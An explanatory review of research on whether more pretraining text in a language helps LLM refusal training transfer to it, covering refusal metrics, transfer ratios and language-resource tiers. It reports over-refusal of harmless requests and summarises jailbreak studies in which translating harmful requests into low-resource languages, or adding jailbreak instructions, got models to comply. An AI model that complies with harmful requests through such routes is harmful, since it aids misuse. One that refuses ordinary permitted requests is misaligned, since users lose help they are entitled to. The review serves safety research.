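# Does more pretraining data in a language make refusal behavior transfer better?

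## How a language model learns to refuse, and what it means for refusal to transfer

A large language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from a vast collection of documents. Developers who turn such a model into a chatbot also teach it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or making a bomb, and to answer everything else as usual. They do most of this teaching in English. Some of the refusal behavior carries over to other languages, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer, but the effect is uneven. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave harmful answers to under 1% of a set of harmful requests in English and to nearly half of the same requests in Zulu or Scots Gaelic.

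A common explanation is that the models were trained on too little Zulu text. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and report that several identify pretraining coverage, the amount of text in a language used in the first stage of training, as the main bottleneck. If that is right, a developer who wants a model to refuse in Yoruba should collect more Yoruba books, news and web pages. Otherwise, the extra text would improve the model's Yoruba without making it refuse more often, and the developer should put the effort elsewhere, for instance into examples of refusal written in Yoruba.

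The two possibilities are hard to tell apart from the outside, because languages with little pretraining text usually get little safety training too. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis et al., 2025) examined 24 top-ranked models with published system reports. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. Lower refusal rates in languages with less text therefore do not, on their own, show that the lack of text is the cause.

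### From raw text to refusal

The first stage of training is pretraining. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens, which are whole words if the words are common and fragments of words if they are rare. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a base model. To add a language later, a developer can resume the same procedure on new text, which is called continued pretraining.

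A base model is trained only to continue text. Safety fine-tuning then teaches it to refuse some requests. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, developers write or generate harmful requests paired with refusals, mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and train the model to predict the replies token by token, much as in pretraining.

Other methods train the model on comparisons between answers. In one, people pick the better of two answers to the same request, and their choices train a reward model, which scores answers. The language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the reward model and learns directly from the comparisons (*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, 2026). Each training item contains a request, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Training widens the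 gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, measured against the same gap in a frozen copy of the model from before training. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces a dataset for 12 European languages in which the chosen answer to a harmful request is always a refusal and the rejected answer always complies.

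Refusal training uses far less data than pretraining. One of Krasnodębska and colleagues' training runs used 2,889 items, all in English, which could not have taught the model Slovenian. If the model refuses more often in Slovenian afterwards, the English examples must have changed something that the two languages already shared inside the model, and that sharing most likely came from pretraining. This is the best reason to expect that more pretraining text in a language would help refusal transfer to it.

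### What has to go right when a request arrives

If a model's safety training was in English, it must complete five steps in sequence to refuse a harmful request in Swahili. Extra Swahili text in pretraining would help with some of these steps more than others.

The tokenizer first splits the request into tokens. Developers build the tokenizer from a sample of text before pretraining starts, and it tends to split words from a language that is scarce in that sample into many short tokens (researchers call the average number of tokens per word "fertility"). Including more Swahili in the sample can reduce the number of tokens per Swahili word. Adding Swahili later, in continued pretraining, doesn't change how words are split unless the developer also changes the tokenizer.

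Next the model has to represent what the request means. The case for more pretraining data is most direct here, because a model learns a language by training on text in it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, asked models to summarize the goal of harmful requests in English and to label their intent. Four small models, with 3 to 14 billion weights each, recovered 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% when they were in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Larger and commercial models recovered 60.1% to 94.7% in the same four languages. It is impossible to say whether they did better because they were trained on more text or because they are bigger, since their developers do not publish how much of each language went into training.

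After understanding a request, a model must still recognize it as harmful, and that recognition must trigger a refusal. A model can do the first without the second. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, compared the internal activity of three models on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference in activity, called the harmfulness direction, still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in languages where the models seldom refused. More pretraining text in Swahili could plausibly improve recognition by bringing the model's representation of a Swahili sentence closer to that of its English equivalent. If the failure comes after recognition, the case for more text is weaker, because the text would have to help indirectly, by making the harmfulness signal in Swahili as strong as the one that triggers refusal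 in English.

Last, the model writes its reply. Refusing takes little language skill. When Krasnodębska and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b with harmful requests in 12 languages, it almost always replied with the same short English refusal. A harmful answer takes much more skill, because it has to be usable. Extra pretraining text may well make this step less safe, since a model that writes better Swahili is also better able to comply with a harmful request in Swahili. Even in theory, then, more text is not guaranteed to improve safety.

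### Counting refusals

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests. The model refuses 60, gives harmful answers to 25, and gives irrelevant or garbled answers to the other 15 because it did not understand them. Its harmful refusal rate is 60%. Its unsafe response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, is 25%. The last 15 are incomprehension responses. To find the harmless refusal rate, also called over-refusal, the tester sends a separate set of harmless requests and measures the share the model refuses.

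Many studies record only whether a reply was harmful, which counts the 60 refusals and the 15 garbled replies together. A model can then look safer in a language simply because it is worse at it. Early signs of this appeared in the 2023 tests of GPT-4, which sorted replies into harmful, refused and unclear. Hmong and Guarani had lower unsafe response rates than Zulu because many more of the replies were unclear.

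Nawal and colleagues measured the effect more closely. They gave models 296 harmful tasks, each with the address of a web page that the model could fetch, and scored the answers that the models wrote after fetching it. In the four small models, the unsafe response rate fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% across Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The drop came from unusable answers, which rose from 8.2% to 22.0% of responses, while refusals stayed near 25%. The researchers also split the tasks, excluding those about copyrighted text, by whether a model had understood the request in the separate comprehension test. Where it had, the unsafe response rate did not fall (67.9% in English, 71.0% in the other four languages). Where it had not, the rate fell from 63.8% to 53.7%.

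An automated judge sorted these replies and no human checked its categories, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the comprehension test and the sorting both indicate that the distortion mostly affects small models. In the larger and commercial models, genuine refusals made up more than half of the non-harmful answers in every language.

Counting only refusals of harmful requests can also mislead, because a model may refuse harmless requests nearly as often. Aziz and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused more harmful requests in Yoruba than in Swahili (43.5% against 22.9%), but also more harmless ones (39.8% against 9.0%). The gap between the two refusal rates was 3.7 percentage points in Yoruba, 13.9 in Swahili and 89.1 in English, so the model hardly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in Yoruba.

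Safety fine-tuning changes both rates, often in opposite directions. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) further trained released models on multilingual refusals and harmless answers, first with supervised examples and then with DPO. They tested the trained models on harmful requests in 60 languages and on harmless versions of those requests, which replace the dangerous terms but keep the rest of the wording.

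| Model | Measure | As released | After supervised training | After DPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Unsafe response rate | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Harmless refusal rate | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe response rate | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless refusal rate | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

The supervised training was a clear success on both models when measured only by unsafe response rates, but it also led Olmo to refuse more than a quarter of the harmless requests.

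The harmless refusal rate depends heavily on which requests are tested, so rates from different test sets cannot be compared. gpt-oss-20b refused 32% to 45% of the harmless twins of harmful requests, while giving harmful answers to under 1% of the harmful versions. Part of that refusal rate comes from mislabeled requests, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Refusals are rare on ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused none in English and 2.0% in Zulu, and that the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages.

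Averages over languages can also hide poor results in individual languages. Yong and colleagues took published safety scores for ten languages and added each model's lowest score to the table. Vicuna, an early open chatbot, averaged 69.3 out of 100 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower worst score (62.6 against 70.1).

### The level of refusal and its transfer

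All of these rates describe a level, that is, how a model behaves in a language at one moment. Transfer is a change, so measuring it takes a test before the safety fine-tuning and another one after. The transfer ratio puts the two together:

transfer ratio = (fall in the unsafe response rate in the target language) ÷ (fall in the unsafe response rate in the language of the fine-tuning)

To see why the distinction matters, suppose a developer fine-tunes a model only in English and tests it in English and two other languages, A and B.

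| Language | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Fall | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 10% | 70 points | – |
| A | 80% | 45% | 35 points | 0.5 |
| B | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 0.07 |

Anyone who tested only the finished model would find A and B equally unsafe, even though half of the English improvement transferred to A and almost none to B.

Real before-and-after figures are scarce because most models are released after safety training. Krasnodębska and colleagues got around this by using versions of Meta's Llama models whose refusal behavior other developers had removed. After English-only training, the unsafe response rate of the 70-billion-weight version fell from 81.1% to 0.05% in English, from 49.8% to 1.4% in German and from 73.3% to 19.8% in Slovenian. The transfer ratio was therefore 0.60 for German and 0.66 for Slovenian.

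This result is odd, because the model ended up far safer in German. It arose because the unsafe response rate started lower in German, so even a drop to zero would have given a ratio of only 0.61. Relative to its starting level, the rate fell by 97% in German and by 73% in Slovenian. In Polish, it started above English at 88.9% and fell to 2.1%, giving a ratio of 1.07. These models had also been through Meta's own safety training before it was removed, so some of what looks like transfer from English may be the models recovering something they had learned before.

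Because the transfer ratio depends on the unsafe response rate before safety fine-tuning, adding pretraining text in a language can raise the ratio without making the finished model safer. Suppose language B began at 50% only because the model failed to understand many of the requests, and the developer then adds enough text in B to pretraining for the model to understand them. Its unsafe response rate in B might now be 80% before safety fine-tuning, like that of A, and 45% again after the English fine-tuning. The transfer ratio would rise from 0.07 to 0.5, but the finished model would give as many harmful answers in B as it did before.

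## How much training text a language has, and what "low-resource" means

To test whether more pretraining text in a language makes refusal transfer better, a researcher has to know how much text in that language a model learned from. For most models, only the developer knows this. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Apertus* that most so-called open models have downloadable weights but no public training data, and that their developers often disclose little about the data beyond the total number of tokens. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as the amount of text in a language on the public web, to sort languages into high-, medium- and low-resource tiers. These proxies measure different things, so a language's tier can depend on which one a researcher uses.

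Apertus, the pair of models that Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe, is an exception. A Swiss project led by researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich trained the models on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages and published the scripts that prepared the data. About 40% of the training mix was in languages other than English. The multilingual text came from FineWeb2, a public collection of web pages sorted by language. *FineWeb2* (2025) lists 9.1 billion words of Lithuanian, 2.7 billion of Urdu and 1.2 billion of Belarusian. The Apertus team then removed toxic text, personal information and pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, so the models were not trained on all of this text.

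### Tokens, shares and web pages

The most direct measure of how much training text a language has is its number of tokens. Papers often give a percentage of the training mix instead, which is hard to interpret without the total. In Apertus's 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens. The largest mix in one set of experiments in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) has about 224 billion tokens, so 0.1% is about 0.2 billion.

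In the same experiments, the researchers raised English from 20% of the mix (22 billion tokens) to 60% (134 billion) while keeping the amount of text in other languages nearly constant. Arabic stayed near 3.3 billion tokens, but its share fell from 3.0% to 1.5%. A plot of refusal in Arabic against its share would therefore put the first and last mixes at different points on the axis, while a plot against tokens would put them at almost the same point.

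Common Crawl, the organization behind a large public archive of the web, runs a language detector over the HTML pages it collects and publishes the percentage in each language. Safety researchers often use this percentage, called crawl share here, in place of a language's share of a model's actual training data. The detector, CLD2, can identify 160 languages, and each page counts once, under its main language. Aziz and colleagues, who call crawl share a coarse proxy, classed 23 languages as high-resource if they made up more than 1% of pages, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%.

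A language's share of crawled pages is a coarse measure of its training text. A one-line page counts as much as a long article, and a language that CLD2 cannot identify has no share of its own. In *M-GATE*, a test of how well models command 30 languages, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) warn that detection errors probably make the figures too low for languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Developers also don't train models on the crawl unchanged. Languages other than English account for about 59% of the pages in the crawl that Burkert and colleagues used, but only about 40% of Apertus's training mix.

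The shares are not arbitrary, though, because a different count gives similar figures for Persian and Arabic. The web survey W3Techs counts websites instead of pages, and *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) compares the two counts for July 2026. Persian had 0.9% of websites and 0.70% of pages, and Arabic had 0.6% and 0.65%. The gap was wider for English, at about 50% and 41%, but no tier classification depends on that difference.

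The cutoffs are more misleading than the counts. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) sorts the 24 official languages of the European Union using the same two thresholds. Estonian, with 0.13% of the crawl, is classed as medium-resource, while Latvian, with 0.09%, is classed as low-resource, like Maltese, which has 0.004%. Yet FineWeb2 contains 6.6 billion words of Estonian and 5.4 billion of Latvian. In volume, Latvian is close to Estonian and far from Maltese.

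### Datasets, translations and speakers

Another common scale makes little use of web text. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts almost 2,500 languages into classes from 0 to 5, based on the number of labeled datasets in two research catalogs and the number of Wikipedia pages, which stands in for the amount of unlabeled text. A labeled dataset is one that people have annotated for some task, for instance by marking the names in each sentence. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Japanese and French. Class 0 has 2,191 languages, which have hardly any data of either kind.

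This is an awkward measure for a study of pretraining. Joshi and colleagues describe class 3, which includes Indonesian and Hebrew, as languages with a strong web presence but too little labeled data. Such a language could move up a class if researchers labeled more of its text, even with no new text for pretraining. The scale also counts each dataset as one unit, whatever its size, and dates from 2020.

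No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a translation project at Meta, sorts languages by their amount of parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. This makes sense for translation systems, which learn from such pairs. But a chatbot learns mostly from ordinary text, and a language can have plenty of that but few translations.

Some scales take the number of speakers into account. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) calls a language low-resource if it has less than 0.1% of websites. It also divides each language's share of websites by its native speakers' share of the world population, which gives English 10.59 and Spanish 0.96, although Spanish has more native speakers. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) sorts languages into twelve classes by number of speakers and vitality, which ranges from institutional to extinct. Both scales are useful for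 asking which communities technology neglects, but they don't measure how much text a model was trained on.

### Why equal files can contain unequal text

Developers who do publish figures sometimes give them in bytes, but the same number of bytes holds fewer characters in some scripts than in others. UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the web, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and three for a character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali. A one-gigabyte file of plain English therefore contains about a billion characters. A one-gigabyte file of Hindi contains slightly more than a third as many, since its spaces and punctuation still take one byte each.

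Counting characters would not fix the problem, because a character carries more information in some scripts than in others. Chinese takes many bytes per character but needs fewer characters to say the same thing. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, folded both effects into one number by comparing texts that exist in translation:

byte premium = (bytes needed for a text in the language) ÷ (bytes needed for the same text in English)

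Burmese has a byte premium of 5.10 and Georgian one of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian contains about as much as 230 megabytes of English (1 ÷ 4.34 = 0.23). The uncorrected size therefore overstates the amount of Georgian training content by a factor of more than four. Correcting for this is sensible, but the practical value is less certain. When Arnett and colleagues predicted how well models perform in different languages, corrected sizes gave better predictions than reported ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

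Word counts are also hard to compare across languages. FineWeb2 has about 37 gigabytes of Tamil and 36 of Croatian, but 1.9 billion words of Tamil and 6.6 billion of Croatian. Part of the difference comes from the encoding, and part from grammar, since Tamil often expresses in one word what other languages express in several. Token counts have a similar problem, because the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

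### What the text consists of

Even an exact count of a language's training text would not show what the text is about or how good it is. *Lost in Translation* (2023) reports that web text in low- and medium-resource languages is more often pornographic, nonsensical or not language at all. Much of the clean text comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages to state media outlets.

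Some text is also labeled as the wrong language. Before anyone can count pages in Urdu, a program has to identify them, and a mislabeled page adds junk to one language's total and removes real text from another's. These programs still need checking on web text, and Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) is a benchmark for doing so in 109 languages. Scanned books add other errors. Keet and Khumalo (2023), in *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks*, describe how scanning software built for English can "correct" the isiZulu word *wena* to "wend".

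A small amount of suitable text can be more useful than a large amount of the wrong kind. Keet and Khumalo cite an experiment on a spellchecker for modern isiZulu, in which a model trained on about 20,000 tokens of current news outperformed one trained on the Bible. A spellchecker is very different from a chatbot, but the kind of text could easily matter for refusal too. If a model's training text in a language is mainly scripture and parliamentary records, it may contain few of the everyday words for scams, drugs or computer break-ins. The model would then have difficulty recognizing a harmful request, however many tokens it was trained on.

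### How studies sort the same languages

Because studies use so many criteria, they disagree about how to classify languages, including some that often appear in safety tests. The table compares six sources. Aziz and colleagues and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) use crawl share with the same cutoffs. Burkert and colleagues combine crawl share with ratings of a language's digital and institutional support. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) covers speech models, and *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) covers reasoning across languages. Ivanova (2026) lists the classes of Joshi and colleagues in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*.

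| Language | By crawl share | By combined ratings | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Medium (Aziz and colleagues) | Top of three tiers (Burkert and colleagues) | Mid (*What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*) |
| Thai | Medium (Aziz and colleagues) | Middle tier (Burkert and colleagues) | Class 3 (Ivanova) |
| Polish | High (Aziz and colleagues) | Top tier (Burkert and colleagues) | Class 4 (Ivanova); mid (*What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*) |
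| Urdu | Low (*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*) | – | Mid (*What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*) |
| Belarusian | – | – | Class 3, but "low-resourced" (Ivanova); mid (*Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*) |

Burkert and colleagues put Arabic in their top tier and Czech and Indonesian in the middle one, even though Arabic has a smaller share of crawled pages (0.65%, compared with 1.15% for Czech and 1.10% for Indonesian). They rank Arabic higher because the major AI companies give it dedicated training after pretraining, and dedicated testing. This is reasonable for a language benchmark, but it would be a serious problem in a study of refusal, because later training is the main alternative explanation for why models refuse more in some languages, and the tiers already partly reflect it.

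A footnote in the paper on PolyRefuse, a widely used set of translated harmful and harmless requests, describes Polish, Thai and Yoruba together as mid- and low-resource. Ivanova objects that only Yoruba is clearly low-resource, since the Joshi classes put Polish in class 4, Thai in class 3 and Yoruba in class 2. The objection is reasonable, but "low-resource" is hard to define even with these classes. Belarusian is also in class 3, yet Ivanova counts it as low-resource because it has few research datasets and UNESCO considers it vulnerable.

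*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* places Bengali in the medium tier of its own list and, in the same appendix, in the low tier of MultiJail, an older set of harmful requests in several languages. When two papers report an average for "low-resource languages", they may be averaging over different kinds of language, which may explain part of any disagreement between them.

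### Objections to the label

Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers on low-resource languages and found that researchers use the term for four kinds of shortage: political and economic disadvantage; a lack of people or internet access; a lack of resources such as data, software and grammars; and speakers' lack of say in what gets built. A lack of data was the most common criterion, but researchers meant different things by it. In the 20 most studied languages, the most common complaint was a lack of labeled data (39.8%), which has little to do with pretraining. A lack of online text accounted for 6.9%.

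Nigatu and colleagues also show how much languages in one Joshi class can differ. Cherokee and Kalaallisut are both in class 1, but Cherokee is endangered, with about 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 and is the official language of Greenland. Collecting more text is a realistic plan for Kalaallisut, but Cherokee needs new speakers first. They ask researchers who use the term "low-resource" to state which resource is low, because otherwise nobody can tell what would help or when a language has stopped being low-resource.

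Keet and Khumalo object to counting resources at all, because any count misses some, sometimes for trivial reasons. Joshi and colleagues, for example, list one Congolese language only as "Mbosi", so their search would have missed papers that spell it "Mboshi". Keet and Khumalo instead propose five levels, from very low to very high, judged on eleven features that include the state of the grammar books and whether a spellchecker exists. Only English reaches the highest level. These levels give a truer picture of what it is like to work on a language, but they are less useful for isolating the effect of pretraining text because they mix even more factors into one scale.

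### What a correlation with the label can show

In safety studies, a language labeled low-resource usually differs from English in many ways at once. It has less pretraining text, and that text is noisier and narrower. It often uses a script that few other languages use, and tokenizers tend to cut its words into more pieces. It may have no close relative with enough text to help the model, though Belarusian has Russian. Models also usually get little safety training in it. For example, the later training stages that turned Apertus into a chatbot covered only 149 languages. Researchers may also test models in the language with poorer translations and grade the replies less accurately.

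In the 23 languages that Aziz and colleagues studied, resource level is closely related to script, language family and translation quality. Seven of the ten high-resource languages use the Latin alphabet, compared with two of the six low-resource ones. Eight of the ten are Indo-European, compared with one of the six. The researchers checked their machine translations by translating the harmful requests back into English and scoring their similarity to the originals out of 100. The scores ranged from 93.2 to 96.4 in the high-resource languages and from 88.1 to 94.5 in the low-resource ones. Human raters also checked the automated grader in each of the six low-resource languages and agreed with it on 88% to 97% of replies. Most of the disagreements were over replies that the grader had wrongly counted as refusals.

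If refusal falls steadily from high-resource to low-resource languages, the cause may not be the amount of text. Script, language family, translation quality and safety training also change between the tiers, so each will correlate with refusal whether or not it has any effect. Statistical controls can separate these factors only if the sample includes languages that break the pattern, such as one with plenty of text in a rare script, or one with little text but a close relative that has a lot. A sample of two dozen languages has few of those. Comparing two copies of a model that differ only in the amount of Swahili in their training data would be more convincing.

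The label still has some use. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. The scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of crawl share, meaning that each tenfold increase in share went with a roughly equal rise in score. Crawl share, which is publicly available, therefore accounts for about three quarters of the variation between languages in that test (0.86² = 0.74). Newer models do less badly in languages with little text, so a low share should worry developers somewhat less than it once did.

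A developer deciding where to test a chatbot first can use the label "low-resource" without knowing the cause. The label's breadth even helps here, because a language that accounts for 0.01% of the web is likely to have several of these problems together, and any one of them could weaken refusal. If the guess is wrong, the developer has only run an unnecessary test. Skipping tests in Arabic or Polish because some list calls them high-resource is much riskier.

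## How refusal rates rise and fall with the amount of text

In 2023, two research teams reported that models refuse less often in languages with less text. They tested versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so their rates come from models that few people still use. Most later work nevertheless starts from the pattern they found.

### The first tests

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* used AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests in English. The researchers machine-translated the requests into 12 languages, four in each of three resource tiers, then translated GPT-4's replies back into English and sorted them by hand. On average, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3.4% of the requests in the high-resource languages, 8.3% in the mid-resource ones and 35.2% in the low-resource ones. The paper's headline figure of 79% is the share of requests that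 got a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages. No single language exceeded 53.1%.

Refusal rates on harmful prompts fell even more abruptly, from an average of 95.2% in the high tier to 88.7% in the middle tier and 21.3% in the low tier. Part of the last drop came from unclear replies, which made up about two thirds of all replies in Hmong and Guarani.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, began by machine-translating 15 harmful requests into 30 languages. They sorted the languages into high, medium and low tiers by share of web crawl data, with cutoffs at 1% and 0.1%. ChatGPT's unsafe response rate rose from about 11% in the high tier to 55% in the low tier.

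Fifteen requests are too few to show much about any one language, so the team then built MultiJail, a set of 315 English requests that native speakers translated into nine other languages.

| Model | English | High (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | Medium (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | Low (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, unsafe response rate | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
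| GPT-4, unsafe response rate | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to get harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. That is correct on average, but the ChatGPT result depends heavily on Bengali, where the rate was 28.3%. Swahili and Javanese, the other low-resource languages, averaged 8.3%, which is below the medium-resource average, and Swahili had the same rate as Vietnamese (7.9%). The GPT-4 result depends less on Bengali, since the low-resource average is still 8.9% without it.

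The effect of language also disappeared when the team added a jailbreak instruction, a text written to override a model's safety training. ChatGPT's unsafe response rate was then between 79% and 82% in all three tiers.

### Three open models in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues provide much better data, though on small models released in 2024. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. They used Google Translate for all the translations and GPT-4o-mini to classify whether each reply was a refusal. The tiers are again based on crawl share. The table gives refusal rates for harmful requests, with rates for harmless requests in parentheses.

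| Model | High (10 languages) | Medium (7 languages) | Low (6 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% (0.9%) | 74.4% (2.5%) | 28.8% (13.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% (0.6%) | 69.8% (1.1%) | 32.5% (5.9%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% (1.7%) | 92.5% (1.6%) | 70.3% (10.1%) |
| Average | 87.9% (1.0%) | 78.9% (1.7%) | 43.9% (9.9%) |

The decline is worse when harmless refusals are also counted. The gap between the harmful and harmless refusal rates is 87 points in the high tier, 77 in the medium tier and 34 in the low tier. Yoruba accounts for much of the over-refusal. Without it, the low-tier harmless refusal rate falls to 6.5%, while the harmful refusal rate stays at 43.9%.

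Not all of the other 56% of replies to harmful requests in the low tier were harmful answers, because the grader was told to count replies showing that the model had not understood the request as non-refusals.

The grader also tended to count too many refusals. The researchers checked 600 low-tier replies by hand, half of them to harmful requests. The grader agreed with them on 92.5% of these replies (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.79), but it counted 146 refusals where they counted 127. The true refusal rate in the low tier is therefore probably somewhat below 43.9%, and the errors make the gap look smaller than it is. The researchers did not do this check for the high and medium tiers.

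### How sharply refusal drops

On average, the refusal rate falls by 9 points from the high tier to the medium tier and by 35 from the medium tier to the low tier. The second drop is larger in all three models. The contrast is most striking in Gemma, whose rate falls by 2 points and then 22. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in a 2023 study, falling by 7 points and then 67, although that study sorted its languages differently.

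The most obvious interpretation is that the effect saturates, so extra text helps a lot when a language has very little and helps less as the amount grows. If that is right, and if the text is the cause, doubling the Polish text in a training mix would hardly change how often the model refuses in Polish, but doubling the Khmer text might change the Khmer refusal rate noticeably.

Part of the bend, however, comes from how the tiers divide the languages. Burkert and colleagues list crawl shares for 11 of the 23 languages. The geometric mean share is 6.1% for the seven high-tier languages and 0.59% for the three medium-tier languages, a tenfold drop in text. Khmer, the only low-tier language on the list, has 0.009%, a further 65-fold drop. Averaged over the three models, the refusal rate in these 11 languages falls by about 7 points per tenfold drop in text from the high tier to the medium tier,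 and by about 16 from the medium tier to the low tier. The second decline is still steeper, but by a factor of about two instead of four.

The curve also has to flatten near the top whatever the cause, because a model that already refuses 95% of harmful requests has little room to improve. Odds have no such ceiling. In the high tier, the models refused 7.3 harmful requests for every one they did not refuse, compared with 3.7 in the medium tier and 0.8 in the low tier. The odds therefore roughly halve from the high tier to the medium tier, then fall by a factor of nearly five from medium to low. If the odds halved with every tenfold drop in text, a 65-fold drop would divide them by about 3.5, so a steady decline in the odds would produce most of the bend in the curve.

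Saturation remains after this correction, because a steady effect per tenfold increase is a form of diminishing returns. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% of the web would improve the odds of refusal as much as going from 1% to 10%, which takes a hundred times as much additional text. The data do not establish a threshold below which refusal suddenly collapses.

The results also depend on the grader, especially the drop from the high tier to the medium tier. Aziz and colleagues repeated GPT-4o-mini's grading with two safety-moderation classifiers, Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. The drop from high to medium is about 8 points with Qwen3Guard, close to the original 9, but about 3 with PolyGuard, which supports only four of the seven medium-tier languages. PolyGuard supports no low-tier languages, so it can't be used to check the drop from medium to low. In the four low-tier languages that Qwen3Guard supports,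 the average harmful refusal rate is 49%, compared with 48% under GPT-4o-mini. The large drop from medium to low therefore does not seem to be an artifact of GPT-4o-mini, but the smaller drop from high to medium might be.

### Does the order of the languages match the amount of text?

Tiers put English, with 41% of crawled pages, in the same group as Polish, with 2%. A rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items, uses more of the information. It ranges from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). The table lists the crawl shares that Burkert and colleagues published beside the harmful refusal rates from Aziz and colleagues.

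| Language | Crawl share | Qwen | Llama | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 89.5% | 92.7% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| German | 5.98% | 87.2% | 81.3% | 95.5% | 88.0% |
| Japanese | 5.72% | 80.8% | 57.0% | 89.7% | 75.8% |
| Chinese | 4.99% | 81.3% | 82.0% | 92.1% | 85.1% |
| Spanish | 4.66% | 85.7% | 87.9% | 94.2% | 89.3% |
| French | 4.61% | 85.1% | 90.7% | 95.3% | 90.4% |
| Polish | 2.04% | 87.6% | 80.6% | 94.9% | 87.7% |
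| Korean | 0.84% | 77.3% | 50.5% | 88.3% | 72.0% |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 82.5% | 79.7% | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| Thai | 0.37% | 81.5% | 71.3% | 92.8% | 81.9% |
| Khmer | 0.009% | 31.1% | 44.8% | 74.3% | 50.1% |

The correlation between crawl share and average refusal is 0.59. With only 11 languages, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Without Khmer, the correlation falls to 0.45, and one at least that strong would occur by chance about 19% of the time. Khmer is an unreliable data point because it also had the lowest translation score in the study.

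Within the high tier, a language's share of the pretraining text has almost no relation to its refusal rate. The correlation across the tier's seven listed languages is 0.14, or −0.37 without English. Polish has less than half the share of Chinese but a slightly higher refusal rate. The medium tier has only three languages with listed shares, which is too few for a meaningful correlation. Of those three, Korean has the largest share and the lowest refusal rate.

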